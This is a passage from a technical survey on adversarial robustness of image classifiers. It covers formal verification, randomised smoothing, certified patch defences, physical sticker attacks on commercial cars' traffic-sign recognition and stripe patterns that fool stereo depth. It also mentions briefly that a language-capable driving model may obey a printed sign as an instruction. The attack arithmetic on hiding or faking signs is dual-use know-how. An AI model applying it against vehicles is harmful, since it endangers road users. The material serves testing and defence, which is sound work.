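One study uses industrial standards to derive a limit of fewer than 10⁻¹¹ failures per second for continuously running systems whose failure could injure or kill. Under attack, the networks failed roughly 0.1 times per second on the digits and 100 times per second on CIFAR-10. Even on unaltered images, the rate was about 10⁻⁴ per second. No configuration met the standard, and no defence helped against every attack.

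The exact rates deserve little weight. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that the rates depend on the hardware, because a faster processor makes more mistakes per second with the same network. The standards count dangerous failures of a working system, and a single wrong label may not be a dangerous failure. Meyers and colleagues also report 99.83% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which is higher than the best result Bunzel lists for any network (99.50%), so that measurement may be wrong.

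The conclusion holds despite these objections because the gap is so wide. At ten frames per second, a network that mislabels one camera frame in 1,000 makes 36 mistakes an hour. Any safety argument has to show that the rest of the system catches nearly all of them. The proposed test can be used to reject a network but not to approve one, because even if 100 attacked images produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

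### Does nature ever pick the worst change?

Dust and sensor noise have no connection with the network's gradient, so an engineer might argue that adversarial changes do not matter for a camera that nobody is attacking. The earlier arithmetic supports this argument, since random noise would have to land 388 standard deviations from its average to move the linear score as far as the calculated change did. The undefended ResNet-50 whose accuracy falls to zero under adversarial changes of 4/255 still classifies most ordinary photographs correctly.

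Meyers and colleagues reply that dust, lens flare, poor light, rain and failing sensors all disturb the image, and that some disturbances could be adversarial by accident. They concede that not every disturbance raises the loss, and claim only that the true failure rate lies between the rate on clean test images and the rate under attack. For that ResNet-50, the range is 23% to 100%, which is too wide to be much help. The rate under attack is also not an upper bound on natural failures in general, because fog or a raindrop can change pixel values by far more than the attack budget of 4/255.

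As a compromise, testers can measure probabilistic robustness, the chance that a random change within the budget leaves the answer correct. *PRBench* (2025) provides a benchmark for this. Random changes are closer to sensor noise, but the result depends on which ones the tester draws, and independent noise in each pixel is a poor model of rain. Wang and colleagues note that the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 treats robustness to attacks and robustness to corrupted data as separate properties. That seems right, because neither can replace the other.

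The risk from a pixel attack depends on whether an attacker can change the pixels. Someone with access to a hospital's image archive could alter a stored scan. Altering the signal between a car's camera and its processor requires access to the car's electronics, and someone with that access could probably cause more harm by easier means.

Attacks are still useful to a team that expects no attacker, because they expose weaknesses with very few images. Meyers and colleagues suggest running them as a quick check after every software change, as programmers do with unit tests. A better score is evidence of improvement only if the attack still works properly on the new version, because a change that merely hides the gradients the attack uses would also raise the score.

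## Formal verification of convolutional networks

When an attack fails, a better attack might still succeed. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small CNN that classifies handwritten digits. Each pixel of an image of an 8 could change by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Projected gradient descent, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, found no change that altered the label, but an exhaustive search found one that changed it to "2".

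Formal verification aims to prove that no such change exists. For an image x with correct label y, the statement to prove is usually

f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every wrong label j and every x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε

where f_j is the network's score for label j. If the statement is true, the network is certifiably robust at x, and no attack within the budget can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A program called a verifier calculates a lower bound on the left-hand side. A bound above zero is a proof. A bound below zero settles nothing, because the true minimum may be higher than the bound. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, call a verifier incomplete if it stops at this point and complete if it would always reach a yes or no given enough time.

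### Interval bounds by hand

If two neighbouring pixels have values 0.5 and 0.4, and each can change by up to 0.1, then the first lies in [0.4, 0.6] and the second in [0.3, 0.5].

| | Filter (1, −1) | Filter (−1, 1) | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ReLU | [−0.1, 0.3] | [−0.3, 0.1] | |
| After ReLU | [0, 0.3] | [0, 0.1] | [0, 0.4] |

The true maximum of the sum is 0.3, but interval propagation gives a bound of 0.4 because it treats the two responses as independent, even though both filters use the same pixels. To reach 0.4, the first pixel would have to be both 0.3 brighter and 0.1 darker than the second, which is impossible.

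For a whole layer with weights W and offsets b, Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its midpoint μ and radius r:

new μ = Wμ + b, new r = |W|r

The output of the filter (1, −1) has a midpoint of 0.1 and a radius of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which gives [−0.1, 0.3] again. This method takes about as much computation as running the network twice. However, the overestimates build up from layer to layer, and for a network trained in the ordinary way the final intervals are often too wide to prove anything.

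### Linear bounds and case splitting

Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared inputs. Let d be the first pixel minus the second, which lies between −0.1 and 0.3. The two responses are ReLU(d) and ReLU(−d). For a ReLU whose input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, a straight line gives an upper limit:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

This gives ReLU(d) ≤ 0.75d + 0.075 and ReLU(−d) ≤ −0.25d + 0.075. Their sum is at most 0.5d + 0.15, which reaches the true maximum of 0.3 when d = 0.3. The verifier recovers this maximum because the terms in d partly cancel, which cannot happen with interval bounds.

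The bound is exact here only because the maximum falls at the end of the range, where the lines touch the ReLUs. At d = 0, the lines allow a sum of 0.15, although the true sum is 0, and this error carries into the bounds for later layers. The line below each ReLU can have any slope from 0 to 1, so the verifier can adjust the slopes to tighten its bounds.

Branch-and-bound removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases. If d is at least 0, the second response is 0 and the first is at most 0.3. If d is negative, the first response is 0 and the second is at most 0.1. The exact maximum over both cases is therefore 0.3. In a real network, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign, bounds the two cases separately, discards any case it has proved, and splits the rest again. With 50 such ReLUs there could be 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵, so the method depends on bounds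 tight enough to discard most cases early.

Each split adds a condition, such as d ≥ 0. Earlier fast bounding methods could not use these conditions, so verifiers solved a slow linear program for every case. Wang, Zhang and colleagues add each condition to the bound with an adjustable multiplier, which lets the whole calculation run on a graphics processor. They report that this is up to a thousand times faster than solving the linear programs.

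### What convolution changes

Each output of a convolution is a linear function of only a few inputs, so its bounds are quick to compute. Earlier verifiers often lost this advantage by converting each convolutional layer into a fully connected one. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) showed that linear bounds on a convolution followed by a ReLU can keep the form of a convolution. The weights in these bounds vary with position because the slopes of the ReLU bounds do, but each bound still involves only a small neighbourhood of inputs. This made verification up to 17 times faster.

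Weight sharing does not reduce the number of cases in an exact search. One filter produces 50,176 responses on a 224×224 feature map, and the ReLU applied to each can be on or off independently. Max pooling adds more cases because any of the four values in a 2×2 window could be the largest. Average pooling and strides add none because they are linear. Boopathy and colleagues cite a proof that finding the smallest adversarial change to a ReLU network's input is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast for every network.

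### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers at the annual VNN-COMP, where each task consists of a network, a statement to prove or refute, and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams with 13 tools, and 24 benchmarks.

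The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the linear bounds and case splitting described above. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks (94%), producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with about 2,700 and 2,600.

The 94% figure is a poor guide to performance on image networks because 1,080 of the tasks involve tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven image benchmarks.

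| Benchmark | Networks | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNets, 2.5–3.8 million weights | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet, 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16, 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Object detection | YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | CNNs with mostly binary weights, 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
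| Certified training | Seven-layer CNNs | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformers, about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

It solved 618 of these 795 tasks, or 78%. The VGG-16 result is impressive for such a large network, but some of those 18 tasks allow only a single pixel to change. The organisers of the two ResNet benchmarks removed images that could already be proved with simple bounds, so the share proved would be higher on an ordinary sample. But the developers of these networks had trained them with such bounds, which makes proofs much easier than for the network in a typical product.

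The detector benchmark requires a proof that at least one box still reports the object. Such a proof does not rule out an extra box around something that isn't there. The clearest failure was on the traffic-sign benchmark, where no tool proved any case. Its networks had accuracies of 82% to 96% on German signs, and it tests each network on three images, with five perturbation budgets per image, from 1 to 15 brightness steps.

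### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the main track. α,β-CROWN gave one and NeuralSAT gave 94, while the organisers recorded none for Vibecheck. A false counterexample is easy to detect by running it through the network, but a false proof is detected only if somebody finds a real counterexample.

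The tool Act reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, while the overall winner managed 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with known failures, so the competition could not show whether Act's extra proofs were right. Act's ten wrong answers on other benchmarks are a reason to doubt them. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

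Rounding is another source of error. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs with limited precision, and two machines may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. The difference matters only when two scores are almost equal, but a search for the worst case tends to find inputs where they are.

### Accuracy and provability

Gowal and colleagues also used interval bounds during training. Their loss includes the worst-case scores that the intervals allow, so training adjusts the weights to narrow the intervals. This lowers accuracy, as recent networks in the VNN-COMP report show. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network.

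| Dataset and budget | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9 | 28.4 | 4.0 |

Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the predicted label is correct and the proof succeeds. The wide network seems less robust than the narrow one at 2/255, but this may only reflect the time limit. The wide network's true robust accuracy lies between 60.3% and 74.6%, and the narrow network's lies between 66.0% and 72.6%.

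Progress at the larger budget, 8/255, has been slow. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.0% of CIFAR-10 images in 2018, and the best figure is now 35.5%. The RobustBench leader at this budget has no proof of robustness, but it keeps 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. It also misclassifies only 6% of unaltered images, while the best certified network misclassifies 43%, so insisting on a proof would be a bad choice for most products.

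### Brightness, shifts and rotation

Pixel budgets poorly describe the changes that occur in camera images. Robustness to a change in brightness is easier to verify than robustness to a pixel budget of the same size, because all pixels change together. If both pixels in the worked example brighten by the same amount b, up to 0.1, the filter (1, −1) always gives (0.5 + b) − (0.4 + b) = 0.1, whereas independent changes gave anything from −0.1 to 0.3. Until a pixel reaches pure black or white, its value is a linear function of b, so a verifier can use b as its only unknown.

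Shifts by whole pixels can be verified by running the network on every shifted image. Shifts of up to 15 pixels in each direction produce only 961 images, so testing them all is a complete proof for that photograph. Fractional shifts and rotations are harder because each new pixel's value comes from a point between the original pixels and has to be blended from its neighbours. As the angle of rotation changes, the blended value follows a kinked curve. A rotation of one degree moves the corners of a 224-pixel image by almost three pixels, and a pixel beside a sharp edge could go from black to white within that range. If the verifier gives every such pixel its own interval of possible values, the set of images it checks includes a vast number that no rotation can produce.

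*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) encloses each pixel's curve between bounds made of straight pieces, which existing verifiers can use directly. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier that runs on graphics processors and was 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, fast enough to use during training. They applied it to a driving network. It also helps that rotation, scaling and a shift in two directions have only four parameters in total, compared with 150,528 pixel values. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) compared large ImageNet classifiers under all of these changes at once, on a desktop computer.

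Realistic camera motion remains difficult to verify. VNN-COMP's MetaRoom benchmark uses small CNNs that classify indoor objects in 32×56-pixel images, and tests them against tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 millimetres forwards or backwards, or a turn of about 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 tasks and refuted six, but covering one centimetre of movement at that scale would take 500 successful proofs for each scene.

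### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the analysis of the network's layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier f and build a new one, g. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of it, runs f on each, and returns the most common label. If f returns the top label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g keeps its label for every change with an ℓ2 size below

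R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The guarantee works because a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues show that, for a given p_A, the top label loses votes fastest when the classifier's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. With p_A = 0.9, that boundary is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise away from the image, which is again 0.64. Any smaller shift leaves the top label with more than half the votes. The argument does not depend on the architecture, so it applies equally to CNNs and transformers.

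An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 allows one value to change by 163 of its 255 brightness steps, or every value in a 224×224 colour image to change by less than half a step. Changing every value by 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet, would require a radius of about 6.1. More noise gives larger radii but makes the image harder to classify. In the 2019 experiments, a smoothed ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3, its certified accuracy was only 12%, and the added noise had reduced its ordinary accuracy to 44%.

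Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image and left a chance of at most 0.1% that the certificate was wrong. That delay might be acceptable for a hospital scan but not for a frame from a car's camera.

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g, so a company that certifies g but deploys the plain network f has no guarantee. Running g without calculating a radius takes less computation. With 100 noisy copies of each image, it took 0.15 seconds per image but abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can deliberately cause abstentions, so the rest of the system needs a safe response when no label arrives.

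### From chosen images to the real world

Nearly all of these proofs cover only a small set of images around one photograph. A product needs to recognise all pedestrians, and nobody can define the set of all pedestrian images in terms of pixel values. If a proof allows each pixel to change by at most 4/255, it does not cover the same pedestrian half a step later, because pixels along the outline change from coat to road. Adding more photographs still leaves almost all the images the camera will see uncovered. The robustness survey by Wang and colleagues accordingly separates local measures, which describe one input, from global ones.

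One reply is that if 66.0% of 10,000 test images have a certificate, the share for new images from the same source is probably within a percentage point of that. A better attack cannot lower this estimate, though it can lower accuracy measured under attack. Like ordinary accuracy, the estimate depends on the test images being typical.

Verification can also start from the physical scene. A VNN-COMP benchmark for a taxiing aircraft connects the controller to an image generator, whose inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. This lets the verifier check the controller over a range of positions and headings. Having only four inputs makes the problem manageable, and α,β-CROWN proved 59 of the 60 statements and refuted the other. The generator is the weak point because the proofs cover only the images it can produce,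 not images from a real runway, which may contain shadows or patches of oil that the generator never produces.

Where the inputs have physical meaning, engineers can state more useful requirements than "the label stays the same". Collins Aerospace contributed CNNs that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings over time. Some of its requirements are that the estimate moves in the right direction as readings change, and others are that it stays within an expected range for given readings. Several tools settled all 62 verification tasks, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. These networks have at most 262,000 weights and 800 inputs.

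Some networks are small enough to verify over their entire operating range. The Cersyve benchmark requires proofs that cover every state of a controlled system, with each state described by two to six numbers, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 tasks. These networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 weights and do not process images. A developer could use such a proof for a controller that acts on a CNN's output, but it would not show that the CNN had detected a pedestrian.

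A network's design can guarantee a property for every image. The alias-free CNN, for example, is invariant to cyclic shifts. This invariance holds even for images of pedestrians nobody has photographed before, but it doesn't guarantee that the label is correct.

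## Adversarial patches and objects in the physical world

An adversarial patch covers only a small part of the image, but the attacker can give the pixels inside it any colours. A certificate for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel therefore gives no protection against a patch. The attacker can also print the patch and stick it on an object without access to the camera or its software.

### How a small pattern dominates the answer

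Many CNNs classify an image by averaging local scores. For a 224-pixel image, the last feature map of a ResNet-50 has 7×7 = 49 positions, each with a score for every class. Suppose the score at every position is 5 for "stop sign" and 0 for "speed limit". If a patch raises the "speed limit" score to 25 at 12 positions, the average for that class becomes 12 × 25 / 49, or 6.1. The network then classifies the image as "speed limit", although "stop sign" still has the higher score at 37 positions. A "speed limit" score of 250 at a single position would have the same effect.

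A small patch can influence many positions in the feature map because their receptive fields overlap. In ResNet-50, each position depends on an area of 483×483 pixels, which is larger than the image. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked this network with patches covering 3% of the image and checked which label each position favoured. The figures are percentages, and ImageNette is a set of ten easy ImageNet classes.

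| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions with a wrong label, no patch | 59.9 | 15.3 | 27.0 |
| Positions with a wrong label, with patch | 84.4 | 56.4 | 67.0 |
| Images misclassified with patch | 99.9 | 99.1 | 95.5 |

On ImageNette, the network misclassified 99% of the images even though 44% of positions still favoured the correct label. The patches had produced abnormally large scores for the wrong class, and a few large scores can outweigh many moderate ones in an average.

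### Patches that work outdoors

A pattern calculated for one photograph may stop working when the camera moves or the light changes. Attackers therefore simulate many views while they calculate the pattern. In general terms, they look for the patch z that will

maximise the average over views v of L(θ, A(x, z, v), y)

where L is the network's loss, as in a pixel attack, and A(x, z, v) is the image x with the patch drawn as it would appear from view v. The views vary in distance, angle and brightness. The resulting pattern may not be the best one for any single view, but it works for many of them. Attackers also have to avoid colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

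The best-known example dates from 2018, when Eykholt and colleagues stuck small stickers on a stop sign and a classifier misread it. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested patches around the edge of traffic signs, using printed signs photographed from various distances and angles. Close to 80% of these attacks succeeded when the attacker had full access to the classifier, but the signs, printed on A4 paper, were much smaller than real ones.

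### Limiting how many features a patch can reach

If large receptive fields spread the damage, small ones should contain it. For a patch p pixels wide, a receptive field r pixels wide and a total stride of s, the number of positions that a patch can affect along each side of the feature map is at most

w = (p + r − 1) / s, rounded up

A patch covering 2% of a 224-pixel image is about 32 pixels wide. With a receptive field of 17 pixels and a stride of 8, w is 6, so the patch can affect at most 36 of the map's 676 positions. For ResNet-50, with a stride of 32, w is 17. The map is only seven positions wide, so the patch can affect all of it.

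PatchGuard combines a network of this kind, such as BagNet, with a safer way of adding up the scores. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero, finds the w×w window with the largest total, deletes that window and adds up the rest.

Suppose the positions outside the patch's reach give a wrong class a total of t, and the patch adds e. The defence deletes the window with the largest total, which removes at least e and leaves a score of at most t, however large e is. The patch can still erase the correct class's score within its own window, and the defence may then delete a second window of evidence for that class. If the correct class would still beat every wrong class after both losses, wherever the patch is, no patch of that size can change the label.

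On ImageNet, PatchGuard certified 26.0% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its accuracy on images without patches was only 54.6%, because a network with a receptive field of 17 by 17 pixels can't detect larger patterns.

### Masking the image twice

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, avoid this loss by keeping an ordinary network and covering parts of the image instead. They use 36 square masks, placed so that at least one of them completely hides any patch of the assumed size. For a 32-pixel patch, each mask is 64 pixels wide. The defence works as follows:

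1. Classify 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the majority and add every mask in turn as a second mask. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

The certificate requires the network to label the clean image correctly under each mask alone and each pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. At least one mask hides the patch and gives the correct label, so the copies in step 1 cannot all agree on a wrong one. In step 2, a wrong minority label fails because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. A correct minority label passes because the first mask on its copy already hides the whole patch, so the label stays correct under every second mask. The proof holds for any network architecture and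 any patch content.

The table compares results on ImageNet for one square patch covering 2% of the image. Greedy Cutout trains the network on masks chosen to be difficult and then applies PatchCleanser.

| Defence | Network | Accuracy without a patch | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | BagNet (CNN) | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| PatchCleanser | ResNet (CNN) | 81.6 | 53.0 |
| PatchCleanser | ViT | 83.9 | 62.1 |
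| Greedy Cutout | ViT | 82.4 | 64.9 |

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports higher figures, 69.8% for a ResNet and 75.5% for a ViT, with only one round of masking. Its masks cover every possible patch position six times. If the labels for the masked copies disagree, the defence returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. The paper proves that the masks cover the patch, but not that this vote is safe. If an attacker lets a seventh copy keep the correct label, the exact-count rule no longer selects that label, and the defence can return a wrong majority label. The figures are therefore weaker evidence than PatchCleanser's. The method may not be faster either, because the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks for these settings.

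### What the certificates cost and assume

PatchCleanser with a ViT took 672 milliseconds per image, too slow for a camera that delivers ten frames a second. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimate in *PatchCURE* that the strongest defences need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended network. Their method runs the first layers, which have small receptive fields, only once, then masks the resulting feature map and repeats only the remaining layers. The fastest version runs at about the speed of an undefended network, and its certified accuracy is at least 18 percentage points higher than that of earlier fast defences.

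All of these guarantees assume a maximum patch size. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy fell to 46.1% when Xiang and colleagues allowed a 64-pixel patch, and to 20.5% with a 112-pixel patch. Splitting the patch in two also helps the attacker. On a sample of 500 images, the defence certified 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the image, but 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. The limit applies to the patch's size in the image, so a sticker on a pedestrian's coat can exceed it as the car approaches.

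Certified accuracy also depends on the task. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs and certified only 1.7% of images with a small CNN and 4.8% with a ResNet-50. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, and without them 30, 50 and 80 signs look the same. Training on masked signs raised certified accuracy to 53.5% for the small CNN and 60.0% for the ResNet-50. It also raised the defended ResNet-50's accuracy against actual digital patches from 74.6% to 85.7%.

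Saxena and colleagues say this training forces the network to rely on cues away from the centre. On a warning sign, part of the pictogram may remain visible, but 30 and 80 signs have the same rim. Any other cue that distinguishes the two speed limits may be a shortcut, so a developer who trains a network this way should repeat the background-swap tests.

A patch can also make an object detector miss an object. ObjectSeeker defends against this by masking the image in many ways and looking for objects in each version. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that ObjectSeeker's certified robustness was 10 to 40 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods, with a loss of about 1% in performance on unattacked images. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially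 with the number of patches. In the same comparison, two defences without certified robustness, PAD and NutNet, performed better than ObjectSeeker against the attack used, though a new attack designed for them might do more damage.

Some systems guarantee only that they will raise an alarm, which is easier to certify than a correct label. One such method, Minority Reports, reached 74.3% on ImageNet in the PatchCleanser experiments. In tests with actual patches, *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports success rates from 6.4% to 94% for different alarm methods and settings. An attacker can set off the alarm on purpose, as with abstentions in randomised smoothing.

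### Tests on four commercial cars

Most attacks on traffic-sign recognition have targeted research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks also work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They do not identify each car, but all four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

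Wang and colleagues chose RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector and had already worked on models other than the one each was designed for. RP2 comes from the researchers who developed the stop-sign stickers. No code was available for the three attacks, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them. The rebuilt attacks had success rates that were higher than the published ones or within three percentage points of them.

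The researchers had no access to the cars' own networks, so they calculated the patches on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. Three attacks and two detectors for each pair made 30 combinations. The researchers drove each car past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time.

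| Attack | Success on other models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Overall | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two succeeded in all three runs, both by hiding the stop sign from the car that recognised both types of sign. That car still recognised every attacked speed-limit sign. FTE failed in every test, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial car.

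The overall result is strong evidence that these patches do not transfer reliably, but the result for any one combination is weak evidence. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about 5% of such tests. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the traffic-sign systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by all five brands, including the brand they did not test.

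### Spatial memorisation

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs may explain much of the difference. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every trial. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location. The researchers call this spatial memorisation.

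It creates a difference between model-level success, the share of camera frames in which an attack fools the detector, and system-level success, whether the car shows the wrong result when the driver needs it. To hide a sign from a car with this memory, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. A false sign has to be detected only once. If f_i is the chance of success at moment i, and the m moments are independent, then

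chance of hiding a sign = f_1 × f_2 × … × f_m

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f_1) × (1 − f_2) × … × (1 − f_m)

If an attack that hides a sign has to work at each of 20 independent moments, and works 90% of the time at each one, it succeeds overall with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once, so with a 5% chance at each moment it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A model-level test would wrongly rank the hiding attack as more effective, because it measures the success rate at a single moment.

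Wang and colleagues applied a similar calculation to the three hiding attacks. They measured printed stop signs over the last 30 metres of an approach and averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and a range of possible memorisation times. "Full access" means that the attacker had the detector being tested. "Transfer" is the average over six other detectors. All figures are percentages.

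| Attack | Full access, frames | Full access, whole approach | Transfer, frames | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

With full access to the detector, RP2 hid the sign in almost every frame between 20 and 30 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so the car would probably detect the sign as it came close. SIB also has a version that creates false stop signs. With full access, its success rate per frame was only about a third of the hiding version's, but its calculated success rate over the whole approach was 87.6%, or 64.2% on other detectors.

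The arithmetic depends on how long a car needs to see a sign before memorising it. One second was enough in the experiments, which did not test shorter times. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 30 metres in 2.2 seconds. If memorising takes a full second, an attack with 90% success at each moment hides the sign in about 79% of approaches. If a single frame from a 20-frame-per-second camera is enough, the same attack hides the sign in about 1% of approaches. The arithmetic also assumes that the attack's success at one moment is independent of its success at the next, which is doubtful because successive frames show nearly the same view. If the attack either succeeded at every moment or failed at every moment, the chance of hiding the sign would stay at 90% and the chance of a false sign at 5%.

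Memorisation cannot fully explain the test results. The only car that did not memorise signs resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign detection, while the car that was fooled did memorise them. Poor transfer of the attacks from the public detectors to the cars' networks probably also contributed. Wang and colleagues could not inspect those networks, so they do not know why one car was so vulnerable.

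### What a physical test must measure

A physical test should measure results over each whole approach to the sign as well as frame by frame. Each run should start farther away than the system normally detects the sign and end after the car passes it. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) already accounts for memorisation in its physical tests of altered signs.

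The test should also record where the first correct detection happens. Wang and colleagues count a hiding attack on a stop sign as a failure if the car displays the sign at any time before passing it. But a car travelling at 30 miles per hour and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 13 metres to stop, so first detecting the sign at 8 metres is too late. The slow tests also gave the cars far more chances to detect the sign than they would have on a road, because a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour and under four seconds at 30.

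False signs need their own test, which Wang and colleagues did not run on the four cars. The pass mark has to be strict, because keeping the chance of a false sign below 1% over 20 independent moments requires a chance below about 0.05% at each moment.

A manufacturer can design patches for the network it ships, which outside researchers usually cannot do. These patches are a harder test, since a patch designed for another network may fail only because it transfers badly. The test should compare the patched sign with a clean sign and, as a control, a sign with a harmless sticker of the same size.

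The number of runs limits what a tester can conclude. To show with 95% confidence that an attack works less than 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 independent runs in which it fails every time. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car for three runs with each sign, and the light would have changed if they had done more. Testers can spread the runs over several days and record the light level each time, or use recorded frames and simulation to find the worst conditions before testing with the car.

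### Stripes that change the measured distance

Printed text exploits a different weakness. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that a driving model that understands language may treat a sign as an instruction. Other physical patterns can mislead a vehicle without exploiting a neural network.

A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in two images taken side by side. The sideways difference between its two positions is called the disparity, and

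distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / disparity

With a focal length of 800 pixels and a gap of 0.1 metres between the two cameras, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 8 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, a disparity of 4 or 12 pixels matches almost as well. Choosing 4 puts the object at 20 metres, and choosing 12 puts it at 6.7 metres.

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can use repeating patterns to control this error. The paper traces the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and to their calibration. The weakness affected two classical matching algorithms, three deep-learning models, a system that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras. With one of the cameras, the ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

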